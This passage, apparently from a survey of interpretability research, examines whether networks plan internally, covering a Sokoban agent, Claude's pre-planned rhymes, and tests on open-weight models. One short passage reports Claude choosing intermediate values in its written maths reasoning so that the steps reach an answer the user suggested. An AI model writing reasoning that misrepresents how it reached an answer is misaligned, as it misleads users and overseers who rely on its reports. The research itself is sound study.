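The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value, and they found no number in the network that gave the value of a whole plan. The waiting time a level required also showed little relation to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. Later findings help explain these results, because directions compete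 square by square and, as far as anyone has found, no route receives a total score. The agent still meets the definition of internal search used here, comparing several possible lines of action, but its method has little in common with a program that completes a list of plans and ranks them.

It is less clear whether the network scores routes by how well they achieve its goal. A route gains support when it connects to a target and loses support when it hits an obstacle, so the network favours routes that lead to the right kind of outcome. Taufeeque and colleagues liken the activations to a Q function, which estimates how much reward will follow from an action in a given situation. But they showed that the activations don't reflect part of the reward. In a level with one route of 7 squares and one of 13, they started the network with each route drawn to within two squares of completion. The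 network chose the longer route, although its six extra pushes reduced the reward by 0.6 points. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two squares short, the network chose the shorter route.

The agent therefore prefers whichever route is finished first or arrives with the stronger signal. This is normally the shorter route, because paths grow at a limited speed, so the network behaves as if it minimised distance, although it doesn't measure it. The direct test for the top rung would be to keep two complete routes in place and change only how good their endings appear, which nobody has done yet. The 2025 paper nevertheless calls the agent a learned optimizer, but whether it is one depends on more than these measurements.

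The mechanism also fails in ways that a proper search would not. The 2024 paper shows a level where the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target, the same kind of conflict that it resolved in the examples of Bush and colleagues. Moving the agent by one square can change which plan it follows for no good reason, and nobody can yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

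### Other networks and other investigators

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRCs from different random starting weights and searched them with an automatic version of their labelling method. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and kernels that extend paths in both directions, and most showed the same suppression between directions. In the main network, this suppression had formed after 19 million steps, less than 1% of training. This solution seems easy to learn by trial and error, at least in this architecture.

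In October 2026, Du and Chung (2026) used the work of Bush and colleagues to test AI scientists in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms internal plans, but withheld the paper and blocked access to the web. The agents worked in Station, a simulated research community where they run experiments and read each other's papers. Du and Chung had divided the original results into eleven findings, and the agents recovered an average of 8.33 (75.8%) across three runs. The agents did best at finding readable plans, did worse at interventions, and missed that plans grow from both ends.

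This is a partial replication at most. The AI agents received a trained network instead of training new ones, so their work doesn't show how often such plans arise. Another model judged whether their reports matched the original findings. Stephen Chung co-wrote both papers, and the language models may have seen the 2025 paper in training. They probably didn't just recite it, since other research systems running the same models recovered less than 20% of the findings. The exercise is useful mainly because investigators who chose their own methods again found readable plans in a Sokoban agent. The five separately trained networks are better evidence that the result is general.

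All five share a design that suits the game unusually well. The network has a place in its memory for every square, applies the same rule everywhere, and repeats it several times per move. A Sokoban plan is mostly a set of routes across a board. Because the designers had already laid out the memory like the board, training only had to find what to store for each square. Guez and colleagues also trained recurrent networks without this layout. One with three layers and three ticks per move solved only 74% of levels, and a smaller one, with one layer and one tick, did not improve when given extra time.

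Recurrence matters less than processing the board as a grid. Taufeeque and colleagues also probed a ResNet, which processes the board as a grid like the DRC but has no memory and starts from scratch at every move. A probe on all its layers predicted about 80% of box moves fifty steps ahead. The plan improved from layer to layer in the first half of the network but, as expected, not from one move to the next. The results they report for this network come from decoding, which is weaker evidence than the interventions on the DRC.

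Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a ResNet, and preliminary signs in a DRC that plays a simplified Pac-Man, another grid-based game. They leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an environment without this convenient grid layout.

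## Planned rhymes in Claude

If a language model plans, it has to hold the plan in general-purpose activations, because it has no grid of squares to lay out a route on. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found an example of such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and studied how it produced the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

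The second line has to make sense and rhyme with "grab it". A model could improvise, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then choosing a last word that fits both the sentence and the sound. Alternatively, it could pick the last word before starting the line and write towards it.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the team set out to show that Claude doesn't plan, which is the natural guess for a system that outputs one token at a time. They expected to find two parallel paths, one for meaning and one for rhyme, that meet at the last word. The causes of "rabbit" should then all combine at the end of the line, whereas if Claude plans, some features for "rabbit" should be active before the line begins.

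### A readable stand-in for the model

To trace what caused "rabbit", the team built a replacement model out of features that people can label, using the method described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025). This model replaces Claude's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder used for the poems had 30 million features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

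The copy is imperfect. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of tests, which left out the easiest tokens. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add fixed correction terms for whatever the transcoder got wrong, and they copy the original model's attention patterns. On that one prompt, the replacement's output now matches the original's exactly, and the direct influence of one feature on another is simple to compute:

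influence = activation of the first feature × weight from the first to the second

If a feature for a rhyming sound has an activation of 3 and its weight to a "rabbit" feature is 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the "rabbit" feature's input. The total input is the sum of all such contributions. An attribution graph shows the features as points and the contributions as arrows. The team removes the points and arrows that have little effect on the word under study, and groups similar features by hand.

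The graph is only a hypothesis about Claude, because the replacement could produce the same output in a different way. And because the replacement copies Claude's attention patterns, the graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested their graphs by changing the same features in Claude itself and checking whether its text changed as predicted.

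### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

The team traced the causes of "rabbit" backward and found important ones at the line break, before the first word of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activate features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". These support features at the end of the second line that make the model output "rabbit". The features for the planned words seem to be the same ones that respond when Claude reads those words, rather than a separate set for planning.

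In the first test, the researchers fixed the text up to "His hunger was like a starving" and changed features only at the line break. They suppressed a feature by setting it to minus ten times its normal value. Without any changes, the model gave "rabbit" 81% and "habit" 19%. Suppressing "rabbit" raised "habit" to 95%, even though "habit" makes little sense after "starving". Suppressing the rhyming sound instead produced animals that fit the sentence but not the rhyme, with "jaguar" at 35% and "cobra" at 21%. When the researchers also injected the sound "ee", the top word was "chimpanzee" at 42%.

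The words in between were the same every time, so these changes can't have worked by altering them. This is forward planning.

The team then repeated an intervention at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting a feature for "green" taken from another poem. The intervention raised the probability of "green" only when applied at the line break. This is a useful control because an injection that simply made the model more likely to say "green" should have worked at least as well just before the last word.

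### Words that lead up to the rhyme

To see whether the plan also affects earlier words, the researchers drew a second graph, for the word "like". The "rabbit" features at the line break were again among the causes. They support features that are active before comparisons such as "like a", which give the sentence a way to end in an animal. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and let the model continue from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit", without "like". So the planned word had helped produce "like", three words before the rhyme. This backward planning puts Claude on the third rung of the ladder, fitted steps.

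Next, the team let the model write the whole second line, sampling 500 lines for each intervention. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these estimates for the last word:

| Change at the line break | Most common last words |
|---|---|
| None | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | it 30%, then many words at about 1% each |
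| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
| Suppress the sound "it" | blabber 5%, grabber 4%, bar 3% |
| Suppress the sound "it" and inject "ee" | glee 14%, see 5%, be 3% |

"Rabbit" ranks only third in the first row because these lines were sampled with some randomness, while the published couplet uses the most likely token at each step. Injecting "green" had the clearest effect. The model wrote lines such as "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green", which has quite a different structure from the original and leads naturally to the new word, but no longer rhymes.

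A change of topic could explain part of this, since a model pushed towards "green" may just write about green things. Some of the sampled lines that end in "sheen" or "red" do have "green" in the middle. But a change of topic alone wouldn't explain why the word comes last in almost three quarters of the lines.

The third row shows that when the team suppressed both planned words, 30% of lines still ended in "it", almost as many as before. The model may plan those endings with features that the team didn't suppress, or it may improvise them.

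The researchers also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The paper lists a line ending in "hare" as a success, so the count may have included close synonyms.

Claude also represents two possible endings at once, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as considering alternatives. There is less evidence that it compares them. Weakening one ending makes the other more probable, but this would happen even without a comparison, as in Cruz's experiment with two lines of play in Leela.

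Lindsey and colleagues also saw Claude work backward on a maths problem too hard for it to calculate. When the prompt suggested an answer, the model chose an intermediate value in its written reasoning so that the remaining steps would lead to that answer. The user supplied the target here, whereas the model had to find its own in the couplet.

### How much the poems establish

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the transcoder may have missed the features, or Claude may not have planned. The 70% success rate doesn't show which explanation is right, because it measures how often the model follows a plan that researchers inserted. The model might follow one even in a poem where it would normally have improvised.

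The strength of the interventions raises a similar doubt. Setting a feature to minus ten times its normal value does more than remove a plan, and may push the model away from the word. The attribution graphs help because they describe the model's normal activity, and they pointed to the line break before the team tried any intervention. The two kinds of evidence are much more convincing together than either would be alone.

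The poems are also examples the team selected because the method worked on them. The team estimates that its graphs give satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tries. It presents its case studies as proof that a mechanism exists and makes no claim about how common it is. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release its weights, but they can use the method on other models. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, has published replications and extensions that Anthropic worked on with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations.

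The plan is only one word, about seven words away, while the plans in FAR AI's Sokoban agent cover fifty steps. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model can't have a ready-made feature for every complex plan, so it would presumably have to combine several features. They leave open how this would work.

### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

In May 2026, Anthropic returned to the carrot couplet with a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two modified copies of the model under study. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so the description has to contain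 information about the activation. The trained pairs recover 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

At the line break after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentions a rabbit as the likely end of the rhyme. This alone is weak evidence of a plan. The copy that writes the description is a capable language model, and it might produce the rabbit itself if the activation encodes the carrot and the sound "it". The descriptions also contain invented details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the one for this couplet includes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt.

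The researchers therefore tested the description by editing it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", then had the second copy turn both versions back into activations. The difference between the two activations, Δ, gives a direction for steering. They added it to the model's activation h at the line break only:

new h = h + α × (length of h) × Δ / (length of Δ)

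The number α sets the strength. Once α reached 0.5, making the added part half as long as the original activation, "rabbit" no longer appeared as the rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers.

The result is less clean than in Haiku. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a success rate of roughly 50%, and some lines were incoherent, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Their example of a successful edit, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", keeps the original sentence structure and changes only the adjective and the noun. This example supports forward planning more than backward planning, since "like a" can lead to "mouse" as well as to "rabbit".

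They also tried replacing the whole activation at the line break with the one reconstructed from the edited description. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, this consistently produced "mouse" when done at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. It had no effect on Opus 4.6. The larger model may hold its plan at another layer or spread it over several tokens, or the reconstruction may have been too inaccurate. Opus 4.6 may also have seen the couplet in training and remembered the ending, since it had been public since March 2025. The Haiku result is firmer, as it confirms the original finding with a method that doesn't depend on the transcoder.

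### Planned words among other unspoken thoughts

Two months later, Anthropic connected planned rhymes to a more general mechanism. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which finds words that a model is disposed to say now or later. The paper measures how a small change in the activations at one token affects the last layer at that token and all later ones, and averages this over 1,000 texts. The average, a matrix J for each layer, translates a middle layer's activations into the format of the last layer:

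scores for all words = W × Norm(J × h)

W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activations into word scores. The highest-scoring words form a readable list. Averaging over many texts separates an activation's general tendency to make the model mention a word from its effect in one sentence.

Anthropic calls the collection of these word patterns the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when Claude writes a couplet, the planned rhyme appears in the J-space at the start of the line, and swapping it for another word changes the whole line. The lens picks out words that the model may say later, so finding a planned word with it is not very surprising. The swap is stronger evidence because it shows that the rest of the line depends on the planned word.

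The same space holds intermediate steps in other tasks. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude represents "spider" there without writing it, and replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Planning a rhyme therefore seems to use a store of concepts shared across tasks, which fits the earlier finding that Claude represents planned words with ordinary word features.

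Anthropic also removed the most active contents of this space throughout the text. Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its rhyming poetry became worse than a much smaller, intact model's. This suggests that Claude needs the space to rhyme well, though not specifically that it needs a plan made at the line break. The intervention removes other active concepts along with any planned rhyme, so it might also damage whatever the model uses to find a rhyme at the last moment.

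## Tests for planning in open-weight language models

Researchers have used open-weight models to study how common planning is, because anyone can download these models and change their activations. The conclusions range from planning being "universal" to its appearing in one model in fourteen. The studies share several models and a task, rhyming couplets, so much of the disagreement must come from differences in what they test for.

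### Reading later words from the activations

Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, continues with "New York City". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) copied its activations at the word "in" into a run on an unrelated prompt to test whether that run would produce the same words. The method worked best when the second prompt had been trained to bring out the information. With that prompt, the second run matched the original run's later tokens more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline based only on which token tends to follow which.

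The test is easier than it sounds because the second run received the correct tokens in between, so it was given "New" before it had to produce "York". It also used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy for the token after that ranged from 26% where GPT-J had been least confident to 95% where it had been most confident, so much of the future text that could be read out was probably easy to predict, such as the rest of a name.

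In ordinary text, linear probes can read upcoming tokens from a model's activations only a short distance ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained such probes on three large models and found that, eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. This distance also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that models trained on strings from an artificial grammar mostly encoded the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths also encoded later steps.

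Whole paragraphs are harder to decode than single tokens, because the same content can take many forms. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, saved the activations of Llama-3.2-3B at the break between two paragraphs and tried to reconstruct the second. One method pasted the activations into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model continue. The other trained a linear map from the activations to a summary vector, which a separate model turned back into text. The team scored each result by its similarity in meaning to the real paragraph, where 1 is a perfect match:

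| What the reconstruction used | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Activations, pasted into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| The first 5 tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Activations, through the linear map | 0.55 |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations at the break therefore contain about as much information about the next paragraph as five of its tokens. Outlines of a whole answer were much harder to decode. The decoded outline matched the real outline's subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but shared even minimal detail with it in only 24%.

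In Gemma-2-9B, the topic of the next paragraph was barely readable before the paragraph break (a similarity of 0.12) and much clearer at the break (0.48). The researchers had assigned both topics, so the model may have retrieved the second one only at the break.

Pochinkov and colleagues use "planning" for any such decodable information, which corresponds to the lowest rung of the ladder. Hanna and Ameisen object that, by this definition, a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 would also be planning.

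In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that probes on a prompt's activations could predict features of the story a model would write, and took this as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen also tested the objection on real models by repeating this experiment. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second that introduces a new animal. A probe on the prompt's last token predicted the animal fairly well in some models, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 for Llama-3-8B.

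Hanna and Ameisen then replaced every layer's activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to the other animal less than 10% of the time and usually wrote the same animal as before. The information the probe had read at that token therefore mostly didn't determine the animal. However, the models could have stored a plan at other tokens, and they could still have inferred the original animal from the opening sentence.

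### Does training make a model prepare for later words?

A language model's activations at one token can help it predict later tokens, because attention carries information forward. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two possible explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something at the current token because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same information happens to be useful at later tokens.

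To tell these apart, they changed what training rewards. Suppose a text has n tokens, and loss(i) measures how badly the model predicts the token after position i. The two kinds of training adjust the computation at position i to reduce different sums:

ordinary training: loss(i) + loss(i+1) + … + loss(n)

myopic training: loss(i) only

A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but it isn't trained to make them useful for later predictions. If it predicts text much worse than an ordinary model, then pre-caching, which means preparing activations for later use, contributes substantially to the ordinary model's performance.

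Wu and colleagues first checked the method on an artificial task in which preparation clearly pays. The model reads a series of random numbers x and usually only has to repeat the current one. Occasionally it has to output this instead:

sin(10x₁) + sin(10x₂) + … + sin(10x₁₀), where x₁ to x₁₀ are the ten previous numbers

Computing the sine of each number as it arrives is useless at that moment but makes the later sum easy. A network trained in the ordinary way learned to do this, even when it had to give the sum only 1% of the time. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for a program that always answers zero.

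On real text, the difference between ordinary and myopic training nearly disappeared. A small GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, while a version that couldn't see earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier tokens. The gap grew with size in Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But those models began from ordinary pretrained versions, so their gaps aren't directly comparable with GPT-2's.

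The small gap in GPT-2 is weaker evidence against planning than it may seem, because pre-caching and planning are different. When a model is about to write "an accountant", representing "accountant" helps it choose "an", the next token, so a myopic model could learn to do this too. A rhyme stored at a line break is a better candidate for pre-caching, since it does little to predict the first word of the next line. Pre-caching also includes much that isn't planning, such as storing information about a word for use at later tokens.

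Seemingly useless information can also appear in a third way, which Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a feature is useful at some positions, training will create it, and it may then also appear at positions where it has no use.

Rofin and colleagues measured how much pre-caching and circuit sharing contributed in a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. For squares that don't affect the next move, they estimated a contribution of 0.55 to 3.05 from pre-caching and 2.93 to 9.91 from circuit sharing (95% confidence intervals, same units). Information about the future can therefore be readable even where training never rewarded the model for preparing it.

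### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen's test for planning uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and a model needs some information about the upcoming noun to choose "an" correctly. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them usually wrote "a" where it was right, but only the 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest always wrote "a".

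In a second task, the model has to say how many animals are left, so it must choose between "is" and "are" before it gives the number. Small models wrote things like "there are 1 dog", where the number was right but the model had not used it to choose the verb.

The researchers traced what led the 14B model to write "an" and found features for "accountant" that activate features for saying "a" or "an". Setting the noun features to zero made "an" less likely in sentences the model had completed correctly. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in sentences it had got wrong. This also worked in the 4B and 8B models, whereas boosting random features did not help.

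A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" feature might raise the score of "an" directly, without any intermediate step. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the feature while holding all others fixed, and most of the effect disappeared. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, much like "New York". They reply that the same mechanism appears in "there is 1 dog left", where that is less plausible. This is good evidence that the model chooses an earlier word to fit a planned one, although the planned word is only two tokens away.

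Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found a similar effect in 23 models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used questions with answers such as "an eye" and "a heart", and steered the model towards the other noun at the end of the question. In every model, this shifted the article towards the one that fits the new noun, before the noun appeared. However, they built the steering direction from questions about eyes and questions about hearts, so steering may change the model's representation of the question's topic. That would change the answer without showing much about how the model plans it.

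A follow-up on Gemma-3-27B gives stronger evidence of planning. One prompt says that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, so the model should answer "there are 3". Steering the model towards an answer of 1 produced "is" in 93% of attempts and "1" in 58%. When the researchers wrote "is" into the prompt instead, the model never answered "1". The steering had therefore changed a representation of the answer, and the verb changed with it.

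### Three studies of rhyming couplets

A rhyme comes several words after the start of a line, so rhyming is a better test of longer plans. The three studies build on Anthropic's example of a couplet about a carrot, in which Claude chose "rabbit" at the line break and wrote the second line to end with it.

Maar and colleagues steered with the difference between two averages. To turn an "-ick" rhyme into an "-ain" rhyme, they added this to the activations at a single token:

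1.5 × (average activation after lines ending in "-ain" − average activation after lines ending in "-ick")

After the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma-2-9B normally wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered toward a different rhyme, it ended the line with "enduring sun and rain", so the words before the rhyme changed too. In most of the 23 models, the new rhyme appeared with steering about as often as the correct rhyme did without it.

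They then tested whether the earlier words in a line prepare for its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the final word, and asked the model to complete what was left. With "brick" gone, the model should produce an "-ick" word more often than chance only if the remaining words favor one. All the models did so. Lines written under steering favored their new rhyme about as strongly as normal lines favored theirs. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal, at least in models with 1 billion parameters or more.

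Hanna and Ameisen reached nearly the opposite conclusion about couplets, and count what their Qwen-3 models do as forward planning. The models show little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Partway through, features that detect the approaching end of the line make the model attend to the end of the first line, where it picks up the rhyming sound. When Hanna and Ameisen changed that sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a fair result, since the models rhyme correctly only about 60% of the time without interference.

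To test for backward planning, the researchers compared two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written while the model was steered towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word from each. If the steered line had been built for the new rhyme, a model steered towards that rhyme should reach it more easily from that line than from the normal one. It reached the rhyme equally well from both. The researchers conclude that Qwen-3 does little backward planning in couplets, though the results for the 8B and 14B models slightly favoured backward planning.

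They also found a few features that promote a specific upcoming word, such as "night" just before the model writes "in the night". Steering with these features in ordinary stories sometimes produced a fitting phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of attempts produced the word in coherent text that the model had adapted to fit the word.

To find where the rhyme is stored, Ma and Rui tested 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word much better than a probe at the first word of the new line. They then patched activations from a line ending in, for example, "fear" into a run on the same line ending in "fright", and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear".

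Patching at the rhyme word worked in nearly all the models, but patching at the line break worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where it changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time. The uncertainty range for that figure is wide (48% to 78%) because the test used only five pairs of lines. Around layer 30 of 62, patching the rhyme word stopped working and patching the line break began to work, so the model had moved the information from the rhyme word to the line break. Five attention heads carry out most of this transfer. Sending the altered rhyme through them alone changed the couplet in 57% of cases.

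In every other model, patching all layers at the line break at once changed the rhyme in at most 7% of cases. Probes had found the rhyme there in some of these models too, so this is another case of information that is present in a model but not used.

| | What has to be true for planning | Intervention | Models | Verdict on couplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Changing the rhyme early changes the ending, and the words before it point to the rhyme | Steering at the first line's last word or the line break | 23 models, 1B to 32B | All plan, larger ones more |
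| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation causes the later word and an earlier context that suits it | Changing rhyme features at the end of the first line | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Forward planning, little backward planning |
| Ma and Rui | Replacing activations at a given place redirects the rhyme | Patching at the rhyme word or the line break | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Only Gemma-3-27B uses the line break |

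### Why the verdicts differ

A changed ending is weak evidence of planning when the intervention is at the word the model must rhyme with ("brick"). Steering there in an early layer is almost the same as editing the prompt to end in another word. A model with no plan would also switch to the new rhyme if it attended to "brick" just before it needed a rhyme.

The line break is a more revealing place to intervene, because it contains no rhyme unless the model has put one there. Maar and colleagues tried it too, and had clear success only with Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B. They therefore agree with Ma and Rui on the observation and disagree about whether it should decide the verdict. (Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma-2-9B.)

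But a model could plan before the line break, by choosing "trick" while processing "brick" and storing it at that token. In Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the rhyme word worked in every layer. Patching replaces everything stored at that token, though, so this result doesn't show whether the model had already chosen a rhyme or had only stored the word it needed to rhyme with. Even Gemma-3-27B could plan well using either the line break or the rhyme word when Maar and colleagues stopped the second line from attending to the other. Planning failed only when they blocked both.

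The tests for fitted steps also measure different things. Maar and colleagues remove the first line and test whether the fragment "And stood for years, enduring every", which lacks its last word, leads to an "-ick" word by itself. Hanna and Ameisen's method would keep the first line, steer the model towards "-ain", and test whether "enduring sun and" makes an "-ain" word more likely than "enduring every" does. The first line and the steering already give the model strong information about the rhyme, which could hide a modest contribution from the words in between.

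Maar and colleagues' test also has a weakness. A second line shares its topic with the first, and some rhyme families have typical topics (many "-ight" words are about night and light), so a fragment could suggest the right family through its topic alone. The steered lines make this less of a concern because they keep the original topic but still suggest the new rhyme. Both studies include Qwen-3 models, so their disagreement about backward planning probably comes more from the tests than from the models.

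A model can plan a rhyme sound or a particular word. In Claude, researchers found features for the words "rabbit" and "habit". Maar and colleagues mostly steered models towards a family of rhymes. When they tried to make a model prefer "night" to "light", or the reverse, they shifted the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. These models seem to settle on a sound well before they settle on a word.

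Whether looking back at the first rhyme word counts as planning depends on when the model does it. If it looks back only when choosing the last word, it is improvising. If it looks back a few words before the end of the line and writes "sun and" because "rain" will follow, it is fitting earlier words to a later one, and it reaches the third rung of the ladder over a short distance.

Judging by the mechanisms researchers have found, a typical open-weight model probably starts the second line without a chosen rhyme word and adapts the last few words once the rhyme starts to affect its output. In Gemma-2-9B, two attention heads carry the rhyme into the second line. They attend to the first line throughout, but usually affect the output only towards the end of the second. In four examples, copying the steered output of these heads into a normal run reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering.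 The end-of-line features in Qwen-3 work in much the same way. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "rabbit" before the line began, which is a longer and more specific plan than any of these studies has demonstrated in an open-weight model.

### Planning in code

Nainani and colleagues applied their pass-or-fail test to Gemma-2-2B. On the carrot couplet, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no component passed. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, so the model had improvised the rhyme rather than planned it.

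They then tested the instruction-tuned version on 60 short Python tasks that it solves. By their criteria, it planned on 13 and improvised on 11. They could not classify the other 36, often because the supposed target already appeared in the prompt or because suppressing a component turned the output into nonsense.

In one task, the program has to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which requires the index 1 near the end of the line. When the model was about to write a comma in the middle of the line, some of its components were already promoting "1". Suppressing those components made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared. The comma is only needed if a sorting rule follows it, so the model appears to have selected the comma to fit the later rule.

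Other examples are less convincing. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, the formula contains the factor (n+2), and the team traces the plan for "2" to the model's first layer, at the word "find" in the prompt. A single layer can hardly have worked out a formula. The component may be doing something else that the solution needs, so suppressing it would break the answer and remove the "2" even if there was no plan. The method counts a component as pointing to a token if that token is among the ten or so it promotes most, and the researchers acknowledge that some components promote a later token along with several unrelated ones.

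The code results also show that a plan can be bad. On the tetrahedral task, the version of Gemma without instruction tuning had components pointing to the correct "2" and others pointing to a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula. When the minus-sign components were suppressed, it wrote the correct one. This comes close to the test for comparison, since removing one candidate changed which solution the model followed. But it is a single case, and the two candidates may just have competed for the next token without the model evaluating where either led.

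### Scale, instruction tuning and practice

All three couplet studies find more signs of planning in larger models, but size alone doesn't explain the differences between models. Gemma-2-9B uses the line break, while the larger Llama-3.1-70B does not. Within the Gemma-3 family, Ma and Rui found no effect at the line break in the 12B model and a large one in the 27B model, though the readable signal grew steadily with size. They leave open what distinguishes the 27B model. Gemma splits the comma and the line break into separate tokens, while Qwen and Llama merge them, but this can't explain why the smaller Gemma-3 models behave differently from the 27B model.

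Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning comes late because it is hard to learn. A model needs a way to represent the planned word and a separate way to use it for each kind of sentence. It will first learn the cases that reduce its training loss most, so it may handle "a" and "an" long before it handles couplets. The 4B and 8B models' results are consistent with partial learning. When these models wrongly wrote "a", they had far fewer active features for the planned noun than when they correctly wrote "an".

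The effect of instruction tuning is less consistent. Maar and colleagues found that tuned models rhymed better than their base versions and generally showed more planning. Hanna and Ameisen found that base versions of Qwen-3 were slightly better at choosing "an", while tuned versions were much better at choosing "is". They attribute this to what the models were trained on, since the "an" task resembles ordinary text and the "is" task involves arithmetic, which tuning emphasises.

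Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 tasks on which the tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version had planned. They conclude that tuning improves the choice of plans but doesn't create the ability to plan. There were few tasks, and the planning tasks may have been harder. The selection also favours the tuned version, because the team kept only tasks which that version had solved.

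Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs could put more pressure on it to plan than ordinary pretraining does, but they don't test this. In pretraining, the model always continues from the correct text. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", it is penalized for that one token and then receives "an" anyway, so "accountant" still fits. A model that learns from its own outputs has to continue from "a", and either writes something ungrammatical or gives up the right noun. The results on instruction tuning are weak evidence on this question, because tuning can change a model in many ways besides training it on its own text.

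Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models, which can reason in writing before they answer, but switched this off for the couplets and the counting task. A more direct test would be to run the same couplets through one model before and after reinforcement learning, and check whether it chooses the rhyme earlier in the line.

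## How far ahead a network of fixed depth can look

The plans that researchers have found in single forward passes are short. Claude plans a rhyme about seven words ahead, and Leela's look-ahead fades around the seventh move. The Sokoban agent plans fifty steps, but its memory lets it continue an unfinished plan from one move to the next, so it can pace in circles while it plans. A chess transformer or an ordinary language model has only its layers to plan with. In theory, those layers allow much longer look-ahead than networks usually learn in training.

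### What a fixed number of layers rules out

A transformer layer can use the results of the layers below it, at its own token or at earlier ones, but not those of the layers above. If layer 40 computes something at one token, layer 41 can use it at any later token, but layer 10 can't. A chain in which each step depends on the one before therefore can't have more steps than the model has layers, however long the text is. A result can reach the lower layers only if the model writes it out as a token, which it then reads as new input.

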